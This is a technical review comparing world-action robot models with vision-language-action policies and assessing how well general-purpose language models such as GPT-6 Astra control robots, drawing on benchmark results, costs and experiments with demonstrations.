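These benchmarks probably overstate the contribution of text, because a model can sometimes guess the answer to a question about a picture without using the picture. They also consist mostly of questions about still images, so they can't show whether a text model can predict what happens when a gripper pushes a cup.

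### How a world-action model works

A VLM learns about objects from images and captions, but as *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains, robot actions are its only training signal about physics once it becomes a VLA. A world-action model usually starts from a video generator instead, and learns to predict future images and actions together. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, break the prediction into two factors:

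$$p(o', a \mid o, q, c) = p(o' \mid o, q, c)\; p(a \mid o, o', q)$$

Here $o$ is the video so far, $o'$ the future video, $a$ the actions, $q$ the state of the robot's joints and $c$ the instruction. The first factor predicts how the scene should change as the robot carries out the instruction. The second, called inverse dynamics, predicts the actions that would produce that change. The instruction appears only in the first factor because, once the model has the future video, it can infer the actions without the instruction.

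In the earlier example, a gripper moves forwards and down towards a cup. A language model that receives the heights 80, 70, 60 and 50 will probably continue with 40 and 30, even if the gripper hits the rim at 45, because the numbers don't include the cup. A video model receives images of the cup and has learned from footage in which hands stop at surfaces and objects tip over when pushed. It is still extending a sequence, but the frames often show what is about to interrupt the pattern. However, video doesn't directly record force or weight, so it also leaves out part of the physics of contact.

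Predicting video also gets more training signal out of each demonstration, because the model has to learn how the scene changes as well as which command the person gave.

In *mimic-video*, Pai, Achenbach and colleagues (2025) tested which of the two factors is harder. They trained a small network to choose actions from a video model's internal features. When those features came from a recording of an expert completing the task, the robot succeeded almost every time, even if the video model had never trained on robot footage. When the features came from the model's own prediction, the robot succeeded less often. Choosing actions therefore seems easy once the robot has a correct picture of the future. The test doesn't show that video models can predict contact, though, because the expert's recording already contained the solution.

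The full system was about ten times as sample-efficient as a traditional VLA design. That comparison counts only recordings that include actions, and the video model had first trained on footage of robots.

### DreamZero

Ye, Ge and colleagues built DreamZero on Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. DreamZero takes in up to 6.6 seconds of past video and generates the next 1.6 seconds of video and motion together. After the robot moves, the system replaces the predicted frames with real ones from the cameras, so errors in the predicted video don't build up. The first version took 5.7 seconds to produce each chunk of actions. The researchers reduced this to 0.15 seconds using two high-end processors.

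DreamZero was trained on about 500 hours of varied recordings from a two-armed robot in 22 environments. The baselines were two VLAs, GR00T N1.6 and π0.5, trained on the same recordings with the same batch size and number of updates. One version of each started from VLM weights alone, and the other from the developers' released policy, which had already been trained on thousands of hours of robot data.

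All the tests used unfamiliar places and objects, with 80 trials per model for each type of task. The table gives the average share of a task that the robot completed.

| Policy | Tasks in the training data | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 62.2% | 39.5% |
| Best VLA that started from a released robot policy | 27.4% | 16.3% |
| VLAs that started from VLM weights | near 0% | below 1% |

The new tasks included ironing and untying shoelaces. The released VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction. DreamZero usually failed because it predicted the wrong video and then followed it accurately.

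The advantage also appeared on a single-armed robot trained with public data. On new tasks, DreamZero completed 49% of the work on average, compared with 33% for π0.5 and 31% for GR00T. DreamZero finished the whole task in only 9 of 40 trials, compared with 5 of 40 for GR00T and 3 of 40 for π0.5. With so few trials, the difference in complete successes is uncertain.

The researchers also compared models of similar size on easy pick-and-place tasks. DreamZero scored 21% with 5 billion parameters and 50% with 14 billion, while VLAs of both sizes scored 0%. But the models differed in more than whether their starting weights came from video or language training. The VLAs kept only the first half of the VLM's layers, used a different action network, and were never trained to predict the future. Any of these differences might explain why they failed.

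A world-action model can also learn from video without recorded actions, which a VLA that learns only to predict actions couldn't use directly. Adding 12 minutes of footage of people doing the new tasks raised DreamZero's score from 38.3% to 54.3%. Both figures have standard errors of about 8 to 10 points, so the gain is promising but uncertain.

### Cosmos Policy

*Cosmos Policy* (2026) comes closer to isolating the value of video pre-training, because it trains the same network from both pre-trained video weights and random weights. The pre-trained version starts from Cosmos-Predict2, a video generator with 2 billion parameters, and keeps its architecture unchanged. It represents actions in the same format as video frames, so it doesn't need a separate action network. A program repeats the numbers in an action chunk until they fill a block the size of a compressed frame. The model learns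 to generate this block alongside future camera images and an estimate of how likely the robot is to succeed from the state those images show.

Cosmos Policy averaged 98.5% on LIBERO, compared with 97.4% for the best VLA tested. On a single-arm version of RoboCasa, it reached 67.1% with 50 demonstrations per task, while the best earlier methods used 300 and scored 66.4%. It also had the highest average score on four tasks with a real two-armed robot.

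Starting from random weights lowered average success in simulation by only 3.9 points. On the real robot, trained on 15 demonstrations of folding a shirt, it lowered the score by 18.7 points to 80.8 and made the motion jerky enough to risk damaging the robot. The larger loss is again consistent with pre-training mattering most when data are scarce, though it comes from one task. The randomly initialized network was also trained for no more steps than the pre-trained one, and it may have needed more.

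As in Takagi's test of GPT-2, the model receives only the current observation, so its gain can't have come from extrapolating from past motion. Instead, it may have learned what usually follows from a given scene.

Predicting the future also lets a robot compare options before it moves. Brooks and colleagues did something similar with a language model on toy problems. Cosmos Policy can generate several action chunks, predict where each would lead, and choose the one with the best expected outcome. After further training on 648 recorded attempts, planning this way raised its score by 12.5 points on two difficult tasks, but it took about five seconds per chunk, which is too slow for a moving target.

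### Better weights or practice at prediction?

World-action models differ from most VLAs in both their starting weights and their training objective, and the objective can matter a great deal. In *TAPESTRY* (2026), a policy that learned video and actions jointly succeeded 78% of the time. Success fell to 0% without the video objective and was 13% when the policy was trained from scratch. In that system, video pre-training helped only when the model kept predicting video during robot training.

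Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, separated the two factors by finding a form of prediction that any visual model can learn. During training, the policy must predict the features $g$ that a frozen encoder extracts from a recorded future image. If its prediction is $\hat g$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos(\hat g, g)\right]$$

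where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$ is the usual loss on actions. The policy never has to generate an image, so a VLM can learn in the same way as a video model. The table shows success on LIBERO-Plus, using the best version of the future-prediction loss for each model.

| Starting weights | Actions only | With future prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2, a video generator (5 billion) | 45.6% | 64.5% |
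| Ovis-U1, an image editor (1.1 billion) | 61.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.5, a VLM (2 billion) | 77.0% | 81.1% |

Future prediction helped all three models, so a VLA can get part of the benefit of a world-action model. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) also found that it generally helps policies built on standard VLMs. The video model started much further behind here than DreamZero's results would suggest, but its pre-trained weights were still useful. On the ordinary LIBERO tasks, the video-based policy scored 97.7% with pre-trained weights and 84.4% with random ones when both versions learned to predict features from a random encoder.

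The VLM-based policy's lead on LIBERO-Plus came mainly from sturdier perception. It scored much higher than the video-based policy when the camera moved (80.8% against 25.4%) or the image was noisy (94.2% against 52.7%). It scored lower when the instructions were reworded (71.7% against 92.6%), so understanding instructions doesn't explain its lead. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two arms, the video-based policy was slightly ahead, with 91.4% against 89.8%. The researchers warn that they can't attribute these gaps to pre-training alone, because the models also differ in size and design.

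*GroundingPI* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides the fairest comparison of many starting points. It connected nine pre-trained models to the same action network and used the same robot data and training budget for all nine on each benchmark. These included two general VLMs, two video generators, and several models specialised in locating objects or understanding robot scenes. No general VLM or video generator ranked in the top two in any of the four tests under unfamiliar conditions.

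The researchers' own model, GroundingPI, performed best. It combines a text model with an image encoder and learns to mark objects with points and boxes. On a humanoid version of RoboCasa, it scored 28.75% with half of the demonstrations, higher than any other model scored with three-quarters of them. Locating objects precisely may therefore matter more than the choice between a general VLM and a video model.

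This is close to the ideal experiment, but the models range from 2 to 5 billion parameters and their pre-training differs in quantity as well as type. The setup also takes features from a single pass through each video model, which leaves out much of what a world-action model normally does. Dong and colleagues describe another experiment, OpenWAM, in which learning to predict the world and learning to act helped each other only when the network had dedicated capacity for actions and an explicit flow of information from the predicted world to the actions. A setup that lacks these could make video look less useful than it is.

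None of these comparisons changes only the type of pre-training while holding model size, robot data and training objective fixed, and a leaderboard can't replace such a test. On RoboTwin, for instance, π0.5 scored 79.8% and LingBot-VA, which starts from a video generator, scored 92.2%. This 12-point gap isn't clear evidence for video, because Yu, Li and colleagues' policy closed most of it with a better recipe and no video model. Their policy started from a VLM, had no additional robot pre-training, and scored 89.8%.

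### The case for keeping language

Robot control systems built on video models still use language. DreamZero processes instructions with a frozen text encoder, and the model behind Cosmos Policy receives its descriptions through T5, a language model. The video generators were also trained on captioned footage, so if they provide a better prior for motion, that prior combines video with text.

Language also specifies goals that a video model might not recognise from motion alone. Ye, Ge and colleagues give the example of moving a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift. A VLA can use web knowledge to do this, but it can't untie a shoelace if its robot data never included that skill. A video model may have the opposite strengths, since footage can show how laces come undone without identifying people by name.

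Long tasks are another reason to keep a language model. DreamZero's memory holds only about six seconds of video, and its developers expect it to need either a separate planner or a much longer memory. Other researchers are already combining the two approaches. UniWAM, a system described in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, adds a reasoning module to a video generator and an action predictor. *World Pilot* (2026) keeps a VLA in control and feeds it a world-action model's compressed prediction of how the scene will change, along with a proposed sequence of actions from the same model.

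Reasoning may matter most when the instruction doesn't state the movement, as when a robot has to arrange number blocks to solve an equation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* that GPT-6 Astra outscored 40 specialised policies on a public benchmark, mainly because it did well on open-ended and unfamiliar tasks. However, it also received written task descriptions that those policies did not.

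## How well do general-purpose models steer robots today?

GPT-6 Astra beat those 40 specialised policies on RoboDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, but completed fewer than a quarter of its trials. In other tests, the same model has scored from 0% to 98%. Much of that variation depends on how much of the motion a model has to produce itself. A model can set the robot's joints, choose where the gripper should go, write a program that controls the robot, or supervise a policy that has already learned to move. It usually does worst when it controls the joints most directly.

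### Setting the joints

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested about a dozen models for Anthropic on several robot bodies, including two with legs, the four-legged Unitree Go2 (12 joints) and the humanoid Unitree G1 (29 joints). No model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the four-legged robot balanced by commanding its motors directly, but it couldn't make it stand up either.

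The researchers paused the simulation while a model chose each command, so slow responses don't explain these failures. Balancing in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models needed 2.5 to 5 seconds per command even without extended reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has similar trouble. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a team from the robotics company Galbot had it set the 22 joints of a simulated hand so that an object already in the hand kept turning at a target rate. With a cylinder, Astra was within the allowed error for 0.5% of the steps, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained on the task with reinforcement learning. With a box-shaped object, the figures were 4.4% and 63.5%. Neither controller dropped the box in any of its five runs, so Astra could hold it but turned it too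 slowly. To turn an object in the hand, some fingers have to let go while others support it, and Astra rarely changed its grip.

The Galbot team also asked Astra to write out a humanoid's walking motion, which a trained controller then tried to follow. Astra had to write 1,625 numbers for each half-second of motion. With a specialised planner, the humanoid crossed the obstacle course in 13 seconds. With Astra, it failed in all five attempts and ended the last one 6.5 m from the goal, even though walking is one of the most repetitive robot motions.

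### Choosing where the gripper goes

An arm fixed to a table can't fall over, and software can work out the joint angles once a model has chosen a position for the gripper. Berman and colleagues tested this form of control on LIBERO. After each movement, the model received camera images and force readings from the gripper, then chose the next change in position, rotation and grip. Full success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%, compared with about 94% for π0. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the highest rate, with 11 successes in 200 trials.

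Newer models usually got further through a task before failing. Trouble locating objects precisely seems to have been a large part of why they failed. When Mythos Preview could move a cursor over the gripper camera's image and get the identity and distance of the object under it, its success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%.

Two months later, GPT-6 Astra did far better on harder tasks. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the RoboDojo test, call their setup "LLM as policy". A general-purpose model, not fine-tuned for the robot, chooses every motion target, with no learned controller between it and the robot. At each turn, the model received three camera images, the positions of both grippers and the joint angles, but no depth measurements. It replied with new targets for one or both grippers. Ordinary software planned the motion and reported how far the grippers were from their targets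 afterward. The model had up to 100 turns per trial.

Astra attempted each of the 42 tasks 50 times. DM0.5 was the best of the 40 public policies. The table gives success rates.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 0.0% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 1.7% |
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
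| Average | 22.48% | 19.34% | 0.88% |

DM0.5 led on three of the five task types, and would have led overall, by 23.7% to 20.4%, without the open-ended tasks. Those tasks require a robot to follow an unusual instruction or work something out. Policies that learn from demonstrations are at their greatest disadvantage there, because RoboDojo provides no demonstrations for them. Astra's first place therefore depends on how much weight the benchmark gives to the open-ended tasks.

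In a task based on mahjong, the robot has to pick the tile that matches its opponent's play. In at least one recorded trial, Astra chose the right tile but still failed the task. It completed none of its 50 attempts, while the best specialised policy succeeded 90% of the time. Astra also never managed to insert tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59% of the time. Astra did better on another task that requires some care with contact, pushing a T-shaped block into place in 60% of trials, while no public policy exceeded 1%.

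Only the language models received the task descriptions from the benchmark's wiki, which include the scoring stages. For a task that involves picking up a named object, the description says the object must rise at least 10 cm. Such details might explain a lead of 3 percentage points, but not why Astra succeeded 25 times as often as GPT-5.5, which received the same descriptions and used the same controls.

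Other teams have obtained different scores from the same model on RoboDojo. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra averaged 15.6% in the basic setup and reached 81.9% with added demonstrations and ten times as many steps allowed. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports 26.9%, but its system let Astra check with the simulator whether it had finished the task, which Zhang and colleagues did not allow. The gap between 15.6% and 26.9% is wider than Astra's lead over DM0.5, so a different setup could easily have reversed their ranking.

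Results on other benchmarks depend heavily on how precise the motion must be. The Galbot study reports that Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials on ten RoboLab tasks, most of which involve one arm picking up and placing objects. Three robot policies that had not trained on those tasks scored between 34% and 36%. Astra's success rate was 11.1% on a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues that has simple instructions but demanding motions, such as moving and rotating an object at the same time while keeping it aligned.

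### Writing a program

A program written by a language model can send commands many times a second without further input from the model. In Berman and colleagues' tests, several models that failed with direct motor commands wrote Python controllers that balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds. But these controllers were fragile. When the robot's possible starting positions included lying on its back, Opus 4.6's program never got it to stand.

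Zhang and colleagues asked Astra to write a program that played a simulated piano with two robot hands, sending 45 joint commands every 0.05 seconds. Astra revised the program after each attempt. The score combined the share of played notes that were correct with the share of the music that the hands played. On a two-handed version of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", Astra reached 0.90 after 33 attempts, about the same as a recorded performance from a reinforcement learning policy (0.89). On an excerpt from a Chopin nocturne, it reached only 0.60 after 150 attempts. Astra could coordinate dozens of joints when it had time to write and test code for the motion, but choosing each movement as the robot goes along is a different skill.

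Newer models have used a similar approach to control a whole humanoid. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave coding agents a simulated Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, an agent had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

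GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But the models got only five dishes in total into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. In the navigation task, every model walked the robot to its goal every time. The interface probably provided much of the walking, because this result would be surprising if the models had balanced the robot joint by joint.

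### Supervising a trained policy

A general-purpose model can also leave most of the movement to a policy trained on robot data and step in when something goes wrong. Berman and colleagues tested this by having a VLA called MolmoAct propose each action for the arm, which the language model then accepted, changed or replaced. The language models all did much better than they had alone, but on the standard LIBERO tasks they all did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview often overrode proposals that would have worked. The researchers then designed three tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do at all, and Mythos Preview's interventions led to some successes on them.

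The Galbot team compared Astra alone, π0.5 alone, and π0.5 with Astra reviewing its proposals. The first three rows below give success rates, and the last gives average scores out of 100, which include partial credit.

| Test | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra supervising π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten RoboDojo tasks | 15.7% | 26% | 48% |
| Ten RoboLab tasks | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| 15 RoboCasa tasks | 22.7% | 33.3% | 38.7% |
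| Ten tasks with multi-fingered hands | 44.2 | 16.6 | 61.6 |

On robots with multi-fingered hands, Astra supplied 12% of the steps but raised π0.5's score by more than 17 points. It mostly corrected missed grasps, dropped objects and bad placements. π0.5 provided the finger coordination that Astra lacked. The RoboDojo gain probably overstates the benefit of combining the two, because the team deliberately chose mostly tasks that π0.5 did badly on.

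The policy doesn't always help. It didn't improve results on RoboLab, where Astra could already do nearly every task alone. On five RoboCasa tasks that combined skills in ways π0.5 hadn't been trained on, adding the policy lowered Astra's success rate from 56% to 36%.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* shows that the supervision has to be close. When Astra set subgoals but didn't check how π0.5 carried them out, RoboDojo success was 5.8%, slightly below the 6.9% that π0.5 managed alone, so setting subgoals was evidently not enough. Success rose to 25.8% when Astra reviewed π0.5's actions in groups of four and could correct them before they ran.

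### Real robots

Zhang and colleagues stopped their hardware trials after Astra repeatedly issued unsafe or physically unreasonable commands, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. One of the 33 trials they kept was a complete success. These trials are a selected sample, so 1 in 33 is not a reliable estimate of Astra's success rate.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes tests of the model on eight real robots. Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth in 2 of 4 trials on one arm, completed 9 of 23 navigation and search trials on a wheeled robot, and failed in all 11 attempts to insert a plug. In one run, repeated grasping heated a robot hand to 62 °C and interrupted the attempt.

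Easier tasks partly explain the gap between 17 out of 18 and 1 out of 33, but the robots in the second study also had more help from people, who wrote down information about each robot, including safety limits and sometimes suitable places to grip an object. On one pair of robot hands, Astra failed all three grasps without human-written grasping routines and succeeded in all three with them. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on real robots, the overall success rate was 40% across tasks ranging from simple pick-and-place to ones that needed careful alignment.

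GPT-6.2 Astra is clearly better at controlling robots than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In Ember-0, a benchmark run by the robotics company XDOF, a real two-armed robot attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times. According to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), average success rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. Success at picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%. The new model also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

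General-purpose models still fail harder tests of robot control. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 both scored zero for physical manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, a new benchmark based on jobs such as making milk tea and coffee, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

### Minutes of thought for seconds of movement

In the Galbot team's last walking attempt, Astra made 250 calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about 2.8 hours of waiting for 30 seconds of motion. The specialised planner needed about 0.08 seconds per plan. On RoboDojo, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports an average of 55 minutes of computation per episode for 8 to 76 seconds of commanded movement. With a real humanoid, Astra spent about 90% of each run computing, and a single manipulation trial took more than an hour.

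In the same study, Astra watched an egg cook in a simulated kitchen that didn't pause while it decided and acted. It correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but the burner wasn't off until about 90 seconds after that, and by then the egg had charred.

The cost is also high. In the Galbot team's 50 direct RoboDojo trials, Astra used 1.132 billion tokens, nearly all of them cached input (earlier material that the model rereads at a reduced price). *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* estimates about $1 per million tokens for this mix, so each trial cost about $23. Only 13 trials succeeded, which brings the cost to about $87 per success. When Astra supervised π0.5 instead, it used 625 million tokens for 24 successes, or about $26 per success.

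Current models respond faster than their predecessors but are still slow. 量子位 reports an average delay of 10.1 seconds per prediction for GPT-6.2 Astra on Ember-0, down from 15 seconds for GPT-6 Astra. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the leading language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a real-robot benchmark. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in tokens. Playground, which evaluates robot models, nevertheless ranks language models first and second in its overall index, ahead of every dedicated robot policy.

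Roboticists disagree about how much these limits will matter. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich considers it entirely possible that one large model will handle both reasoning and action. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on a robot, which would need a smaller model whenever its internet connection failed. Phillip Isola of MIT expects researchers to overcome the delays. But in *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026), written the week Astra was released, he judged robots controlled by language models "far less performant than dedicated solutions". Robots controlled by language models have since outperformed dedicated solutions on some benchmarks, though not on speed or cost.

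### Why these scores can't be credited to language

The companies that develop models like Astra and Fable have trained them on text and images and also taught them to reason at length, write code and use tools. Nobody outside these companies can remove one part of this training and retest the model.

The gap between GPT-5.5 and Astra is a good reason to doubt that language ability explains the results. GPT-5.5 was already a capable language model, but it succeeded in less than 1% of RoboDojo trials with the same instructions and controls as Astra.

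Better vision may be one reason newer models do better. Berman and colleagues replaced the camera images with detailed written descriptions from another model. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, which suggests that the newer models could use the images to extract spatial details that the descriptions left out. Extra reasoning made little difference in most tests. The researchers attribute the gains between generations to other skills, such as better vision, consistency with numbers and understanding of 3D space.

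Training for computer use could have helped as well, because finding the right point on a screen, acting there and checking the result is much like moving a gripper to a point in a camera image. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's announcement also featured detailed 3D models made by Astra, and Williams says this jump in spatial skill led people to try Astra on robots.

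The simplest explanation would be that the training included robot data. Playground believes that laboratories are now fine-tuning their models for robots. It bases this on 21 language models, whose robot ratings mostly rise with their coding benchmark scores. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which makes its odds of outscoring a rival about nine times higher than expected. Fable 5.2's rating is 190 points higher than predicted. Adjusting for a general intelligence index barely changes either gap. But Playground didn't adjust for vision, and a large improvement in spatial perception could produce the same result. The company acknowledges that public results can't identify the cause.

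OpenAI does not appear to have said whether Astra's training included robot data. Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, published an early demonstration in which Astra painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, but the demonstration gives no information about the training. Zhang and colleagues add that the training data may have included material related to RoboDojo, which they could neither measure nor rule out.

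Anthropic has disclosed slightly more. Berman and colleagues describe what "a general-purpose chat model with no robotics training" can already do, apparently referring to the models they tested. The best of those models completed 5.5% of LIBERO tasks when it controlled the gripper directly. If Astra's much higher scores came from training on robot trajectories, it would be more like a VLA than the frozen text models of 2023, even though nobody fine-tuned it for the robots in these tests.

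## Do today's models control robots by extending patterns in the prompt?

GPT-6 Astra receives much the same input that the 2023 proposal relied on, a growing record of positions, commands and results. It might extend patterns in that record, as text-davinci-003 did, or it might use the camera images to work out what to do. If it mainly extends patterns, example trajectories should help, because they contain the pattern. What the numbers stand for should matter little, as long as they stay consistent. Performance should also improve as the record of the model's own actions grows.

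A model that reasons about the scene could also benefit from examples and history, so a gain from either would not be enough to confirm that the model is extending patterns in the prompt. We also need to know what kind of example helps and how the model uses it.

### One demonstration made Astra worse

Zhang and colleagues tested how a demonstration affects Astra's performance on 34 RoboDojo tasks, each with ten layouts (arrangements of the objects). In each of the 340 cases, they compared Astra's attempt without a demonstration with its attempts after one successful demonstration from a different layout of the same task. One version of the demonstration paired camera images with the gripper's positions, written in the same terms as Astra's commands. The other described the same trajectory in prose, without images.

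| Prompt | Success rate | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 22.9% | | |
| Images and positions | 17.9% | 31 | 48 |
| Prose | 12.9% | 18 | 52 |

If a demonstration made no difference, chance would flip outcomes equally often in both directions. A split at least as uneven as 48 to 31 would occur about 7% of the time, so the version with images may have been harmless. A split of 52 to 18 would almost never occur, so the prose version probably hurt performance. Neither version showed signs of a general benefit. On the 15 tasks that Astra never solved without an example, it succeeded in 2 of 150 attempts with images and positions, and in none with prose.

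The numerical version did less harm than prose, as the pattern hypothesis would predict, but it also included images, which could explain the difference.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the decline. Astra may already have understood the tasks and failed on precision, which an example doesn't fix. Or it may have carried over positions that were right only for the demonstrated layout, which would also be extending a pattern, but the wrong one. A single grasp can't show whether the gripper should return to the same place or keep the same offset from the object. Keypoint Action Tokens made this easier to infer by giving the model ten demonstrations and writing the object's position as numbers. Astra had to read the object's position from images, so its prompt had no object coordinates to compare with the grasps.

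### RoboICL reports the opposite

*RoboICL* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used the same model on the same benchmark and found that demonstrations helped. Its prompt consists of records with four parts: the camera images and robot state before a short run of actions, the actions, a receipt showing how the robot carried them out, and the images and state afterwards. Demonstrations and Astra's own actions appear in the same format. In the main setup, the prompt contains 12 records from one demonstration and up to 12 from the current attempt. Without a demonstration, it contains up to 25 from the current attempt.

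RoboICL averaged 50.6 out of 100 on 30 tasks, counting partial credit, compared with 26.9 for Astra, which Zhang and colleagues tested without demonstrations. The gap can't be attributed to demonstrations alone, because the two systems also differ in how they control the robot and what they keep in memory. On the eight open-ended tasks, where neither system had demonstrations, RoboICL still averaged 54.8, compared with 34.4 for Astra.

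A fairer comparison uses RoboICL with and without a demonstration. One demonstration raised the average score from 45.6 to 60.6 across ten tasks with five layouts each. The whole gain came from two tasks: the score for building a tower rose from 16 to 100, and the score for folding clothes rose from 4 to 84. The average on the other eight fell slightly, from 54.5 to 52.8, although one of them had no demonstration available and kept its earlier score.

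The result for folding clothes is also less impressive than it looks, because Astra scored 76 on that task without a demonstration in Zhang and colleagues' setup. The demonstration may have mostly made up for a weakness in how RoboICL controls the robot. The tower result is much better evidence. Astra scored about 16 without a demonstration in both setups, and RoboICL averaged 80.6 with a demonstration when Liu and colleagues extended the test to 50 layouts.

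### What could explain the conflict

| | Zhang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | One | One in the main simulated tests, up to three on a real robot |
| Format | Images with positions, or prose | Images before and after each run of actions, with a receipt |
| Action encoding | Target positions | Small changes in position at each time step |
| Images kept from the current attempt | Last two turns | Up to 12 before-and-after pairs, spread over the attempt |
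| Score | Complete successes | Partial credit |
| Test of one demonstration | 34 tasks, ten layouts each | Ten tasks, five layouts each |

The choice of tasks could explain part of the disagreement in simulation, because RoboICL's gain depends on two of them. Scoring could also contribute, since partial credit could rise without an increase in complete successes. The number of demonstrations can't explain the disagreement, since both teams used one demonstration.

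The action encoding is a plausible cause. Suppose the demonstrator picks up a cup at x = 30 cm, and the new cup is at x = 45 cm. Copying the demonstrated position puts the gripper 15 cm from the new cup. Copying a series of small changes, such as "1 cm down" five times and then "close", works in both layouts once the gripper is above the cup. Copying is therefore much more useful when actions are encoded as relative movements. Neither team tested this by changing only the encoding.

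Memory of the current attempt probably matters as well. Liu and colleagues divided 24 records between the demonstration and the current attempt in different ways, and tested each division on four tasks:

| Records from the demonstration | Records from the current attempt | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 57.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 80.3 |
| 16 | 8 | 80.0 |
| 22 | 2 | 60.8 |

Astra did best when it had plenty of both. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, it kept all the earlier text but only two turns of images, so it may have had too few past images to adapt the example. These averages come from five layouts per task, and Liu and colleagues used them to choose their settings, so the exact figures may not hold on other tasks.

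### Copying a motion and studying it

Liu and colleagues tested Astra on a real robot arm with three tasks, involving a peg, a towel and a small bridge, and ran five trials per task in each condition. The average score rose from 14.5 without a demonstration to 63.3 with one and 78.9 with three. Demonstrations clearly helped here, perhaps because Astra did so badly without them. Eleven of the 15 trials without a demonstration earned no credit.

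The towel results are also some of the best evidence that Astra was copying. After three demonstrations, it scored 100 with the towel from the demonstrations and 90 with an unfamiliar one, but only 40 with a larger one. The goal was still a diagonal fold, but Astra did not reliably adjust its motion to the larger size. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may have followed the demonstrated motion too closely.

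Astra can also learn from demonstrations in a way that is closer to studying and programming than to continuing a sequence. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, it studied the training demonstrations for a task before the test and prepared a package of written advice, reference motions, images and Python programs. These packages raised its success rate from 15.6% to 29.7% on RoboDojo and from 70.8% to 90.8% on four humanoid tasks. In one case, Astra adapted a two-handed motion to a work surface whose height differed by 4 to 5 cm.

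For LIBERO-PRO, the version of LIBERO that moves objects or changes the instruction, the package consisted mainly of strategies and advice on recovering from errors, and contained no reusable coordinates or action sequences. Astra still succeeded in 98.3% of 800 trials, so it evidently didn't need a numerical example to extend. The packages helped less when the test tasks differed from the ones Astra had studied, which suggests that it had learned specific solutions more than general skill with the robot.

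### Does it matter what the numbers mean?

The same study tested Astra on RoboDojo with several action interfaces and no demonstrations. Its success rate was 18.1% with commands that named a direction and a distance, 15.6% with absolute positions for the end effector, and 9.7% with joint angles.

If Astra were simply extending sequences, the choice between positions and joint angles might seem unimportant, since both can describe the same motion. But switching to joint angles also makes the pattern harder. Take an arm with two links of length $L = 30$ cm and let $\theta$ be the bend at the elbow, with $\theta = 0$ when the arm is straight. The distance from shoulder to hand is

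$$r = 2L\cos(\theta/2)$$

| Distance to hand (cm) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow bend | 141° | 120° | 96° | 67° | 0° |

The top row is easy to continue from its first four values. The bottom row describes the same steady movement, but its last step is more than twice as large as the one before. Astra may therefore score lower with joint angles because their meaning is unfamiliar, because the sequence is less regular, or both. The lower score shows that the interface matters, but it is weak evidence against the pattern hypothesis.

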